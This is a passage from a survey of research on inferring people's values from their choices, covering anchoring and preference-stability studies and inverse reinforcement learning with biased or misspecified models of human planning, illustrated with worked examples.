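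Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) found that an arbitrary number could influence how much people would pay for products. They asked 55 business students to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. For each of six products, the students said whether they would pay that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with about $16 for those in the bottom fifth, although nobody thinks those digits are a good reason to want a keyboard.

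The size of this effect is uncertain. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects when they repeated this kind of experiment with ordinary goods. In the original study, nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The arbitrary number seems to have changed how much they would pay, but not which of two similar things they valued more.

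Other studies have found preferences that last. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger (2015) had roughly 1,400 people choose between smaller payments soon and larger payments later. Over two years, the overall pattern of choices hardly changed, and people who were patient at the start tended to remain so, although some individuals changed a lot. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. They found a general willingness to take risks that was very stable when 109 people repeated the measures six months later. It showed up mainly in how people described themselves, whereas the results of tasks involving choices between gambles agreed poorly with one another.

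These results fit together fairly well if people have lasting general concerns but work out many particular choices on the spot. The diner may have cared about both her health and good food for years without ever deciding how much cake a week is too much. An observer could then learn a lot about her concerns and still find no earlier answer to what she wants for lunch today. Likewise, people who contradict their own earlier ratings of a chatbot's answers may have been careless, or they may never have had a firm view.

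### How values compare with grammar

People who speak the same language have to agree on most of its rules, or they couldn't understand each other. That is one reason linguists' judgements about English replicate so well. It also lets a linguist check one speaker's odd sentence against what other speakers accept. People don't need to agree about dessert, so the diner's values are more like a language with one speaker. A linguist could still study one, but would depend heavily on the speaker giving consistent answers.

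Adults are fairly consistent in judging whether simple sentences are grammatical. A tired English speaker may say "the key to the cabinets are", but tiredness is unlikely to change their view of whether it is correct. The diner, however, might well defend cake when she is tired and fruit when she is rested. Values also change for good reasons, as when someone has a child or tries a new kind of film, so a different answer next year needn't mean that either answer was wrong. Some experiments ask people to reconsider inconsistent choices, much as a linguist asks a speaker to think again about a sentence.

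A grammar also lets speakers judge sentences they have never heard. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, from 2025, argues that values have a similar power to generate new cases. Its author, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He can infer this from other things that almost everyone values, such as not getting stung. In his model, the value of an outcome o is

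V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the other outcomes x that it affects

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much better the person expects things to be, as far as x is concerned, if o happens than if it doesn't.

Suppose Miriam, whose flu shot came up earlier, counts having flu as −100 and not having it as 0. She thinks her risk is 10% without a vaccination and 4% with one, so the vaccination's impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she dislikes injections enough to count the vaccination itself as −2, its total value to her is 4, and she will have it. If she wrongly believes that the vaccine does nothing, the impact is 0 and the total is −2, so she will refuse it. An observer who knew about this belief could say she was making a mistake, judged by her own wish to avoid flu.

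The linguists' distinction carries over to values best when people want something only as a means to something else. Their further aim gives a standard for judging the choice, and a false belief or a slip in calculation can explain why they missed it. The confusing electricity tariffs fit this pattern. The structure is less helpful when two basic values conflict. The diner's concern for her health gives her a reason to choose fruit, and her enjoyment of food gives her a reason to choose cake. An observer still needs to know how much each counts, and whether the balance she strikes when rested should also hold when she is tired. A grammar has nothing quite like this, because the rule for relative clauses doesn't conflict with the rule for verbs.

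Even when someone clearly holds a false belief, a helper still has to decide what to do. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone who wants to smoke only because they wrongly think that smoking is harmless, and he leaves the answer open. Values differ most from grammar here, because a helper that classifies the diner's choice of cake as a slip may bring her fruit instead, while a linguist who classifies a sentence as a slip doesn't stop anyone from saying it.

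Infante and colleagues suggest that the word "mistake" makes this kind of interference easier to accept. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate is openly overruling the child, whose wish for chocolate is real. Someone who steers an adult away from cake can say they are only helping her get what she wants. That claim may be true, but it needs better evidence than a linguist needs to mark a sentence as ungrammatical, because she is worse off if it is false.

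Hausman and Brynn Welch make a useful distinction between persuading people with reasons and exploiting flaws in how they make decisions. Persuasion leaves people in control of their own choices. A helper that suspects the diner will regret the cake could tell her why, and then order whatever she asks for.

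## Building known biases into the inference, or learning them

Observers have to assume something about people's mistakes, and random noise is a poor assumption because so many mistakes follow a pattern. Researchers have instead tried writing known biases into the planner or training a system to learn biases from examples.

### A lapse and a detour

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a planner with adjustable settings for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a common form of impatience. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures how impatient they are. If each step is a day and k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the person prefers $100 today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 now, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. When the thirtieth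 day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. A *naive* planner doesn't expect this change of mind, while a *sophisticated* planner predicts it and plans around it.

In their example, Alice is naive and Beth is sophisticated, and both prefer a vegetarian café to a chain of donut stores. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the café is worth 10, a donut is worth 4, and k is 1 per step. One donut store is 4 steps away on the short route to the café, and another is 3 steps away in a different direction.

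| Option | Value from the start | Value from the second store's door |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut store | 4/4 = 1.00 | |
| Second donut store | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/1 = 4.00 |
| Café by the short route (7 steps) | 10/8 = 1.25 | 10/4 = 2.50 |
| Café by a longer route (8 steps) | 10/9 = 1.11 | |

Alice sets off for the café by the short route, reaches the second donut store, and goes in. Beth knows she would do the same, so she takes the longer route and gets to the café.

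If Alice had wanted donuts all along, she would have gone to the nearer store. An observer who looked only at where she ate would miss this and conclude that she wanted donuts. With these numbers, her path implies that the café is worth between 8 and 16 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer store, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second one. Beth's detour implies a value between 9 and 16, because someone who could resist the donuts would have no reason to avoid them.

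A real observer doesn't know k, or whether the person is naive. Evans and colleagues therefore consider many combinations of values, beliefs, impatience, planner type and leftover softmax noise, and score each by how probable it makes the path. From Alice's path, they infer that she is naive or that her choices are very noisy. Beth's path is more ambiguous if the observer isn't sure what she knew, because she may have headed for a noodle shop on the longer route, found it closed, and settled for the café.

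The method can also infer that a person prefers the place she visited less often. In one record, a person ate at the donut chain twice and at the café once, after a detour. The method gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts.

Evans and colleagues then compared these inferences with people's. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area, showed them earlier trips to the café, and asked them to rate explanations of a path like Alice's or Beth's. These people rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The method also scored these three explanations highest for each path. For the record with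 three meals, 27 of 50 people (54%) thought the walker preferred the café. Such a small majority could easily be chance, but the result does suggest that people don't just count visits.

The comparison uses human judgement as the standard, and Evans and colleagues say that finding an alternative is a priority. If people are too quick to explain behaviour by temptation, a method that matches their judgements will contain the same error.

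The normative assumption here is that undiscounted value is what a person really wants, so the pull of a nearby donut is a bias. Someone who thinks that pleasure now matters more could say that Alice did what she wanted at every step. Which biases the modeller includes matters just as much. If he lets the diner's impatience rise when she is tired, he will probably find that she values fruit and that cake tempts her. If he instead includes a fear of her colleagues' opinions that affects her only when she is rested, he could find that she values cake.

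### Limits on planning and attention

Some mistakes happen because people stop thinking too soon. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the orange star becomes harder to find, though no further away, the person goes to the blue one. Softmax can't explain this, because its probabilities depend on how good each option is, not on how hard it is to work that out.

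Their method assumes that people search step by step until they have used up a budget, and it infers that budget together with the goal. This takes less computation than it might seem, because a 20-step search includes every shorter search, so a computer can score all the budgets in one run. In simulated mazes, the method predicted 44% of moves, against 20% for softmax, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The test favoured the method, however, because the simulated walkers used exactly the kind of search it assumes.

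The results with people are more modest. In chess, the method predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best version of an existing approach. But the inferred budgets make sense, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating, and the time available.

Jacob and colleagues also studied a game in which one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out from three. The budget here is the number of rounds of reasoning a speaker does about how the listener will understand a word. Overall, the method was no better than softmax at predicting which colour the speaker meant, but it inferred that the weakest pairs used words literally, while stronger pairs sometimes considered how the other player would interpret their words.

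The chess results depend on assuming that every player wants to win. This is reasonable for rated games, but a parent who loses to a child on purpose would look like someone who hardly thinks ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) applies a similar idea to people who plan a little, act, and plan again, so a failed plan can still be evidence of what the person was trying to do.

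People can also plan well using an incomplete picture of the situation, which psychologists call a *construal*. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a woman who loves a bakery in an enclosed courtyard. She doesn't realise she could reach it through an unlocked building, so she buys her coffee at a fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows every route will infer that she prefers fast food.

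They built mazes on this pattern, with a pink goal, a yellow goal, and blocks with gaps that are easy to miss. One simulated walker preferred pink but ignored the gaps, and could reach pink in only one maze out of three. Standard IRL assigned a high probability to the walker preferring yellow. A method that inferred the construal and the rewards together recovered the preference for pink, because walking the long way round a block with a gap in it is evidence that the walker hasn't noticed the gap.

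Rane and colleagues gave the same task to 100 people. In this hardest case 70% correctly chose pink, and in three easier cases at least 98% were right. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and at 0.76 with standard IRL, but four cases are very few for a correlation. The instructions also gave people the normative assumption, by telling them that walkers always choose their preferred colour if they think they can reach it, and that some might not be paying attention to the gaps. The experiment shows that people can use this assumption when told it, but not how often they would adopt it unprompted.

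*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* reverses the problem by assuming the observer knows what drivers want and inferring what they tend to overlook. Its simulated drivers weigh the benefit of noticing each object against the effort, but they also have habits, such as ignoring ice. From 125 short drives per driver, the method recovered habits about ice and traffic cones well, but those about parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car is ten times that for hitting a cone, so drivers tend to watch for parked cars whatever their habits. The most dangerous habits can therefore be the hardest to detect from ordinary driving.

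The same paper gives an example where a wrong planner produces a visibly bad fit. A driver who ignored ice drove over two icy patches about equally often. Standard IRL, which assumes that drivers notice everything, inferred a bonus for driving on ice. The reconstructed driver used mainly the first patch and sometimes never reached the destination. So behaviour can be evidence against a planner when the observer restricts the possible rewards. The restriction here was severe, and a reward function that could give every action in every square its own value would have fitted much more closely.

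### What a known bias gives away

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that an observer who knows exactly how a person goes wrong can often learn more from them than from someone who never makes mistakes.

Suppose a café offers its customers tea or nothing, and tea is worth 1, 2 or 3 to a particular customer. A perfectly rational customer takes the tea every time in all three cases, so the observer never finds out how much they like it. A softmax customer with a beta of 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, and an observer who watches for long enough can tell these apart. Chan and colleagues measure the difference by the mutual information between the reward and the policy,

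I(reward; policy) = H(reward) − H(reward | policy)

where H is uncertainty, so the right-hand side is how much uncertainty the policy removes. For the rational customer it is zero. For the softmax customer it is the whole of the initial uncertainty, as long as the observer knows beta. The diner's rested lunches are similar. On the fruit reading, her occasional cakes show how strongly she prefers fruit, and if she had always chosen fruit they would show only that she prefers it.

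Systematic biases can also make preferences easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver joining a lane of traffic, who might give any of four weights to keeping up speed. A driver who planned far ahead merged between two cars whatever the weight, so the observer learned almost nothing about it. Short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and merged if they cared less. Watching them gave the observer about as much information as ruling out two of the four weights.

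They also tried eight kinds of bias on small random problems. With enough data, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses made the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour did, for at least one strength of the bias. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the biases made inference harder. On the fruit reading, the lunches the diner chooses when tired are an extreme case, because they reveal nothing about her values.

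All these people were simulated, partly because researchers can't check an inferred reward function against a real person's actual one. The observer also received the exact planner in advance, which is a very large normative assumption. Chan and colleagues accept that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which might work for kitchen tasks but sounds unwise for motorway driving.

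### Learning the planner from data

Because nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of writing it by hand (*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, 2019). They trained a neural network to predict what a person would do, given a map and a reward function. To infer someone's values, they adjusted the reward function until the network's predictions matched the person's behaviour.

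This requires the person to plan in the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. It also isn't enough, because it doesn't rule out the negated version of the person's planner and rewards. They compared two ways to fill the gap:

- **Some known rewards.** The network learned the planner from 7,000 tasks where the researchers knew the rewards, and then inferred the rewards for another 1,000.
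- **Near-optimal behaviour.** The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner. The researchers then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 tasks with unknown rewards.

The tests used twelve simulated people moving around grids. Six were a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two who misjudged the chance of slipping off course. The other six were noisy versions of these. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred reward function.

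| How the method gets its planner | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes softmax | 79.7% |
| Learns from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learns, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The version without the starting point, shown in the last row, inferred almost worthless rewards but was the best at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from a perfect planner. This is a clear example of Christiano's point that a more accurate model of a person needn't be any better at separating values from mistakes.

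Learning the planner introduced error, because the neural network could only approximate planning. For the simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, and the network trained on known rewards recovered 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their averages are more favourable to learning than that conclusion suggests, since the exact planner recovered as little as 9% for some of the noisy people and averaged 72% over all twelve.

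Their two assumptions would affect the interpretation of the diner's choices differently. Assuming that she is nearly optimal favours the changing-taste reading, because it implies the least regret. Knowing what she wants in another setting could favour the fruit reading. For example, if the observer knew that she wanted the cheaper of two identical train tickets, and saw her often buy the more expensive one when tired, it could learn that tiredness spoils her judgement. To apply this to dessert, it would have to assume that tiredness affects both kinds of choice in the same way.

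Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. The training data are many examples of behaviour, each labelled with the rewards behind it. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictions approach the average reward among all the cases that produce the same behaviour. Acting on that average gives the best expected result. Suppose that, among the people in the data who eat the way the diner does, 70% value fruit and the rest value cake. The method would then value fruit at 0.7 and cake at 0.3, and a helper using it would order fruit every time. The guarantee holds only if new people behave like the people in the data.

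The method works very well in simulation. On Shah and colleagues' test, it came close to the maximum for every simulated person and did at least as well as their method with known rewards. This largely overturns their pessimistic conclusion for cases where labels are available. In another test, a robot arm reached towards where an object should go, without picking anything up. A robot trained on rewards inferred from this gesture covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gesture made no progress.

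The method could even learn from an arm that always reached for the mirror image of its target. Behaviour alone could never reveal this error, so the method relies on reward labels, which are its normative assumption. In a simulator the labels are correct because the researchers choose the rewards. For people, somebody has to supply the labels, and a nutritionist and a pastry chef might label the diner's lunches very differently. Schwarzer and colleagues describe learning from estimated rewards as an open problem.

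The method also needs labels for situations that the robot may reach only later. When the labelled situations left gaps, the network sometimes inferred rewards that a robot could collect without doing the task. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations for each, a robot made almost no progress on picking up an object and placing it.

### People who are still learning

All these methods treat the planner as fixed, but people often make fewer mistakes as they gain experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer from someone who improves, such as a film-watcher who tries several genres before settling on thrillers.

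One way to describe improvement is *no regret*, which means that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the person's favourite option simply by guessing that it is whatever they chose last. If the person's total regret after T choices is at most f(T), and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from these guesses is at most 1 + f(T).

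But a lack of regret reveals little beyond the person's favourite. Someone who watches a thriller every night has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, but also none if they like every genre equally. The observer's average prediction error will stay above a fixed amount for at least one of these reward functions, however many nights they watch. If the cinema stops showing thrillers, the observer can't tell whether to suggest a comedy or an evening at home. The perfectly rational tea drinker poses the same difficulty.

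An observer can recover much more from a learner who keeps making softmax errors. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the person's estimate of their own rewards gets closer to the truth, and that the person chooses by softmax from the current estimate. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option, takes logarithms, and divides by beta. If someone has watched thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and romances 10%, and beta is 1, the observer estimates that thrillers are worth ln 2, or 0.69, more than comedies, and comedies ln 3, or 1.10, more than romances.

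The early experiments distort these counts, but less as the record grows. If the person's total error in estimating their rewards grows no faster than the square root of the number of films, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. The bound is weak for options that people rarely choose, because a few more or fewer romances would change the logarithm a lot. A similar guarantee for matching the person's choice probabilities is still a conjecture.

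Both accounts of learning assume that people value what they settle into. That is sensible for films, because trying more of them usually teaches people what they like. It is a bad assumption about smoking, because someone who experiments with cigarettes at 16 and smokes every day by 30 has a record that looks like successful learning, even if they want to quit. The assumption is also doubtful for the diner's lunches, because an observer who thinks she has learned from experience will conclude that she wants cake when she is tired.

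## What happens when the model of mistakes is wrong

No planner describes real people exactly, so anyone who infers values from choices uses one that is at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem misspecification and distinguish it from ambiguity, where several reward functions fit the same behaviour even under the right planner. They think building a complete planner would require answering many of the main questions in fields such as cognitive science and psychology. The practical question is therefore whether a mostly accurate planner leads to a mostly accurate reward function.

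### Good predictions from wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans argued in 2017 that testing how well the planner and the inferred rewards predict new choices is an unreliable check, because nobody observes the rewards directly. A method that adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit will use them to make up for whatever the planner leaves out. For example, if a traveller walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, and the planner doesn't allow for this ignorance, the method may infer that the traveller likes walking.

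In another of their examples, someone has nine days to write a tedious paper. She cares about it a lot but puts it off until the last day. After six days, a method that assumes softmax errors assigns a very high probability to finishing the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally writes it, the estimate only returns to about where it started, because the method now attributes the whole episode to noise. A method that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

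Long-term plans make preferences hard to infer even when the person doesn't procrastinate. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. An observer who understands the plan but gets a few details wrong could easily do worse. The first observer's mistake shows only when circumstances change, for instance if a shortcut appears and the person drops the task. Real records also often leave out what the plan was for. A website may record a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam she passes or the internship she gets because of it.

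Steinhardt and Evans mention a precedent from language modelling, where the programs that best predicted the next word at the time treated text as a simple sequence, and programs based on linguists' tree structures did worse. A method can therefore leave out something real and still predict better than methods that include it.

### How much a small error can cost

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the error in an assumed planner by its KL divergence from the real one. This is the average of log(p/q) over the person's choices, where p is the probability of a choice under the real planner and q is its probability under the assumed one. It is zero when the two planners agree.

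Their first theorem shows that when people choose from a continuous range, even a tiny error in the assumed planner can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. For any assumed planner and any record of choices, there is a real planner that is arbitrarily close to the assumed one and makes the recorded choices the most likely ones, but for which the squared error in the inferred rewards exceeds half its largest possible value.

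Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person picks a point between 0 and 1, and an observer tries to infer which end they prefer. The person prefers 0 but greatly overvalues a range of points next to 1, which is so narrow that it hardly affects the overall probabilities. If the one recorded choice falls inside that range, the observer concludes that the person prefers 1. Hong and colleagues call the example adversarial and doubt that it would happen in practice, which seems fair, since the bias has to occur exactly where the data are.

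Their second theorem limits the damage. If θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̂ the inferred one, then on average

(θ̂ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The theorem assumes that only one reward function would fit best under the right planner. It also assumes *strong log-concavity*, which means that the log probability of each choice, plotted against θ, curves downwards by at least c everywhere.

With plenty of data, the observer picks the θ that minimises the average surprise of the person's choices, where surprise is minus the log probability. At θ*, the average surprise exceeds the lowest that any planner could achieve by exactly the KL divergence. The observer's minimum can't be below that lowest value, so the average surprise at θ* exceeds the observer's minimum by at most the KL divergence. Log-concavity makes the average surprise rise by at least (c/2) × distance² as θ moves away from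 the minimum, so the squared distance from the observer's estimate to θ* is at most 2/c times the KL divergence.

Suppose a diner's true gap between fruit and cake is 1.10, so softmax with a beta of 1 predicts fruit at 75 lunches in 100. A small habit raises the actual number to 80. The KL divergence is 0.007, and the observer infers a gap of 1.39, a squared error of 0.083. Between those two values c is 0.16, so the theorem limits the squared error to 0.088. That limit is close to the actual error, but the guarantee weakens as people become more consistent, because c shrinks to only about 0.01 for someone who picks fruit 99% of the time.

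Log-concavity also fails in some ordinary problems. It requires that an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises never becomes attractive again. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze where going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also tested the idea on a video game in which players land a spacecraft. Ten people played, and many crashed short of the landing pad because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players, then moved the assumed planner step by step from near-perfect play towards the network. The error in the inferred rewards fell as the planner got closer to the network. This is encouraging, but the observer only had to infer one number, the position of the pad.

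In simulations by Chan and colleagues, inference was much worse when the observer assumed softmax for everyone than when the observer knew about people's biases. One simulated person looked at most four steps ahead, so she walked to a small reward nearby and never considered a larger one further away. An observer who assumed softmax concluded that the small reward was worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

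### Which errors the standard planners tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which wrong planners are harmless. Let f be the planner the observer assumes and g the real one. Leaving aside some technical conditions, f is *robust* to g if

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent

Here R₂ is what the person values and R₁ is what the observer infers. "Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions have the same best policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The table gives the results for three common planners, including the maximum-entropy planner, which adds a bonus for unpredictability to the person's rewards.

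| Assumed planner | Real planners that leave the best policies right | Real planners that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Softmax | Any that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Softmax with a different beta |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Maximum entropy with a different bonus |

Under the softmax result, people's errors can follow almost any pattern and the observer will still learn what is best for them, as long as they choose the best option more often than any other in every situation. If fruit is best for the diner, she breaks this condition when she is tired. The result also requires the observer to know her whole policy, and it applies only to the environment where the observer watched her.

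None of the three planners tolerates a wrong discount rate (how heavily people count the future) or a wrong description of how actions lead to new situations. This matters because estimates of people's discount rates vary widely. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct ranking. They examined this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a distance between reward functions. To calculate it, they remove shaping and other changes that don't affect the ranking of policies, scale what is left to length 1, and halve the distance between the results. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank policies identically and 1 when their rankings are opposite. A planner f is *ε-robust* to g if R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂).

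For a planner that ignores shaping, as all three do, any error in the discount rate, however small, provably rules out ε-robustness for every ε below 0.5. The only exception is a world where actions don't affect what happens next. A distance of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees between the two reward functions, which is a large error.

The second diner, for example, feels rested the day after she eats fruit and tired the day after she eats cake. Suppose she values a rested day at 100 more than a tired one, and enjoys cake 89.5 more than fruit. She discounts tomorrow to 0.90 of today, so being rested tomorrow is worth 90 now, and fruit is worth 0.5 more to her than cake. With a beta of 1, she chooses fruit at 62 lunches in 100.

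An observer knows that she values being rested tomorrow at 100, but thinks she discounts this by a factor of 0.91, to 91 today. The observer therefore infers that she enjoys cake 90.5 more than fruit. If a helper combines this 90.5 with the correct discount factor, cake comes out ahead by 0.5. If the helper keeps using 0.91, the two errors cancel and it orders fruit, but they may stop cancelling when her circumstances change.

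This example also helps reconcile the two sets of results. The observer's estimate of how much she enjoys cake is off by about 1%, and the error would shrink with the error in the discount rate, as Hong and colleagues' bound suggests. But large values on each side almost cancel, so a 1% error is enough to reverse the choice. Skalse and Abate show that such cases always exist, but not that they are common. They also suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might rule out these cases, provided the true function is still included.

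Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. With a beta of 1, someone with a slight preference for fruit (a gap of 0.02) chooses it 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5% of the time, so a slightly inaccurate count could confuse the two. This could matter even though neither person seems to care much. Choices reveal only the product of beta and the gap, so both might have strong preferences but choose carelessly.

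### Assuming too much consistency

A wrong beta doesn't affect the ranking of policies when the observer has unlimited data, but with only a few observed choices, beta determines how quickly the observer becomes confident. If the observer is deciding between a gap of +1 and a gap of −1, one slip shifts the odds by a factor of 2.7 when beta is 1 and 148 when beta is 5.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect on simulated experts moving around small grids. They used four values of beta that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal, and paired every assumed value with every true one. They gave the method 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds. They scored the method by comparing the probability it gave to the best action with the probability the expert gave.

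With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed that the experts were less consistent than they were. With more demonstrations, the choice of beta explained more of the variation in the results. Overall, slightly underestimating beta seemed safer than overestimating it. But all the simulated experts followed softmax, so the experiment doesn't show that a low beta protects against systematic errors.

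### Mistaking means for ends

People's choices also depend on what they believe those choices will lead to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

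Confusing values with mistakes can do serious harm. Marklund and colleagues prove this with a world of three situations, which we can picture as being at home, packing a suitcase and being on holiday. A week at home is worth 0, a week of packing −1 and a week on holiday 20. Each week at home gives a 1 in 15 chance of starting to pack, and every holiday ends with a return home. The best plan is to pack whenever possible and then go on holiday. Each cycle takes 17 weeks on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 a week.

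Suppose a helper notices that people choose to pack and assigns packing a reward of 2. The helper calculates that going on holiday earns 22 every 17 weeks, or 1.3 a week, while packing forever earns 2 a week, so it keeps the person packing indefinitely. By the person's own values, this earns −1 a week, the worst possible result.

The general version mixes the true reward r with the value V, which includes everything the person can expect later:

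learned reward = (1 − w) × r + w × V

Packing has a high V because the holiday comes next. With the numbers above, the helper goes wrong once w exceeds about 0.13. For any fixed w above zero, it goes wrong in the same way if the holiday is good enough and chances to pack are rare enough.

Common methods can produce this mixture from people's comparisons of short episodes. If two episodes start in the same situation, people tend to prefer the one that ends with better prospects. A method that assumes people count only the rewards within the episode will treat those prospects as a reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that when each episode is a single step, the learned reward is V plus a constant. Shaping avoids the problem because it subtracts a situation's potential when the person leaves it, so leaving a situation and returning to it gains nothing from the shaping.

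In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, the learned reward was high for climbing, and the trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar problem with an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that learned to value the short exercises might repeat them forever, since a cured patient would stop coming.

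The danger is greatest when the end is hard to reach again and the means are unpleasant but easy to repeat. The theorem covers only the three-situation world, and real learned rewards are unlikely to be such a neat mixture. Still, many worthwhile goals, including passing most exams, fit that description of ends and means.

### Keeping every reward function that might be right

A more cautious observer can avoid choosing a planner. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start instead with an upper limit on each person's regret. They keep every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit:

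feasible set = {R : regret of person k under R ≤ ε_k, for every k}

We can apply this to the original diner by treating her rested and tired selves as two people. Suppose the observer assumes that she loses at most 0.3 per lunch when rested, but sets no useful limit on her losses when tired.

| What she values | Average loss when rested | Average loss when tired | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit always | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
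| Cake always | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| Fruit when rested, cake when tired | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Cake when rested, fruit when tired | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |

Both of the remaining reward functions favour fruit when she is rested, so a helper can order fruit for her then. They differ on what she prefers when tired, so the helper should ask her or leave that choice to her. The limits are normative assumptions. If the observer also set a limit of 0.3 for lunches when she is tired, only the changing-taste reading would remain, even if she had valued fruit all along.

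When a system has to act without asking, Kim and colleagues choose the reward function in the set that makes the demonstrators look best compared with a policy known to be bad. This excludes useless reward functions, such as one that values everything equally, but the system again relies on a single guess.

Another option is to plan for the less favourable possibilities. Bajgar and colleagues infer a probability for each reward function, rather than a set of possible reward functions, and they tried choosing policies that do well on average in the worst tenth of cases. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy 100, this lowered the true score from 70.8 to 66.9 and barely improved the worst tenth, from 49.0 to 49.7. With a slower but more accurate way of calculating the probabilities, it improved the worst tenth from 59.9 to 62.1 without lowering the true score. The benefit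 of caution seems to depend on how accurately the uncertainty is described.

Kim and colleagues prove that their set of candidate reward functions can narrow to the right answer as demonstrators are added, even if none of them is close to optimal. Adding demonstrators never enlarges the set. In one test, each demonstrator knew only one of 20 shortcuts across a grid. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the regret of the truly best policy under the chosen reward function fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

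They found a similar advantage when they trained a small language model on examples from one to five demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. Their method preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Its average across the different numbers of demonstrators was 70%, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

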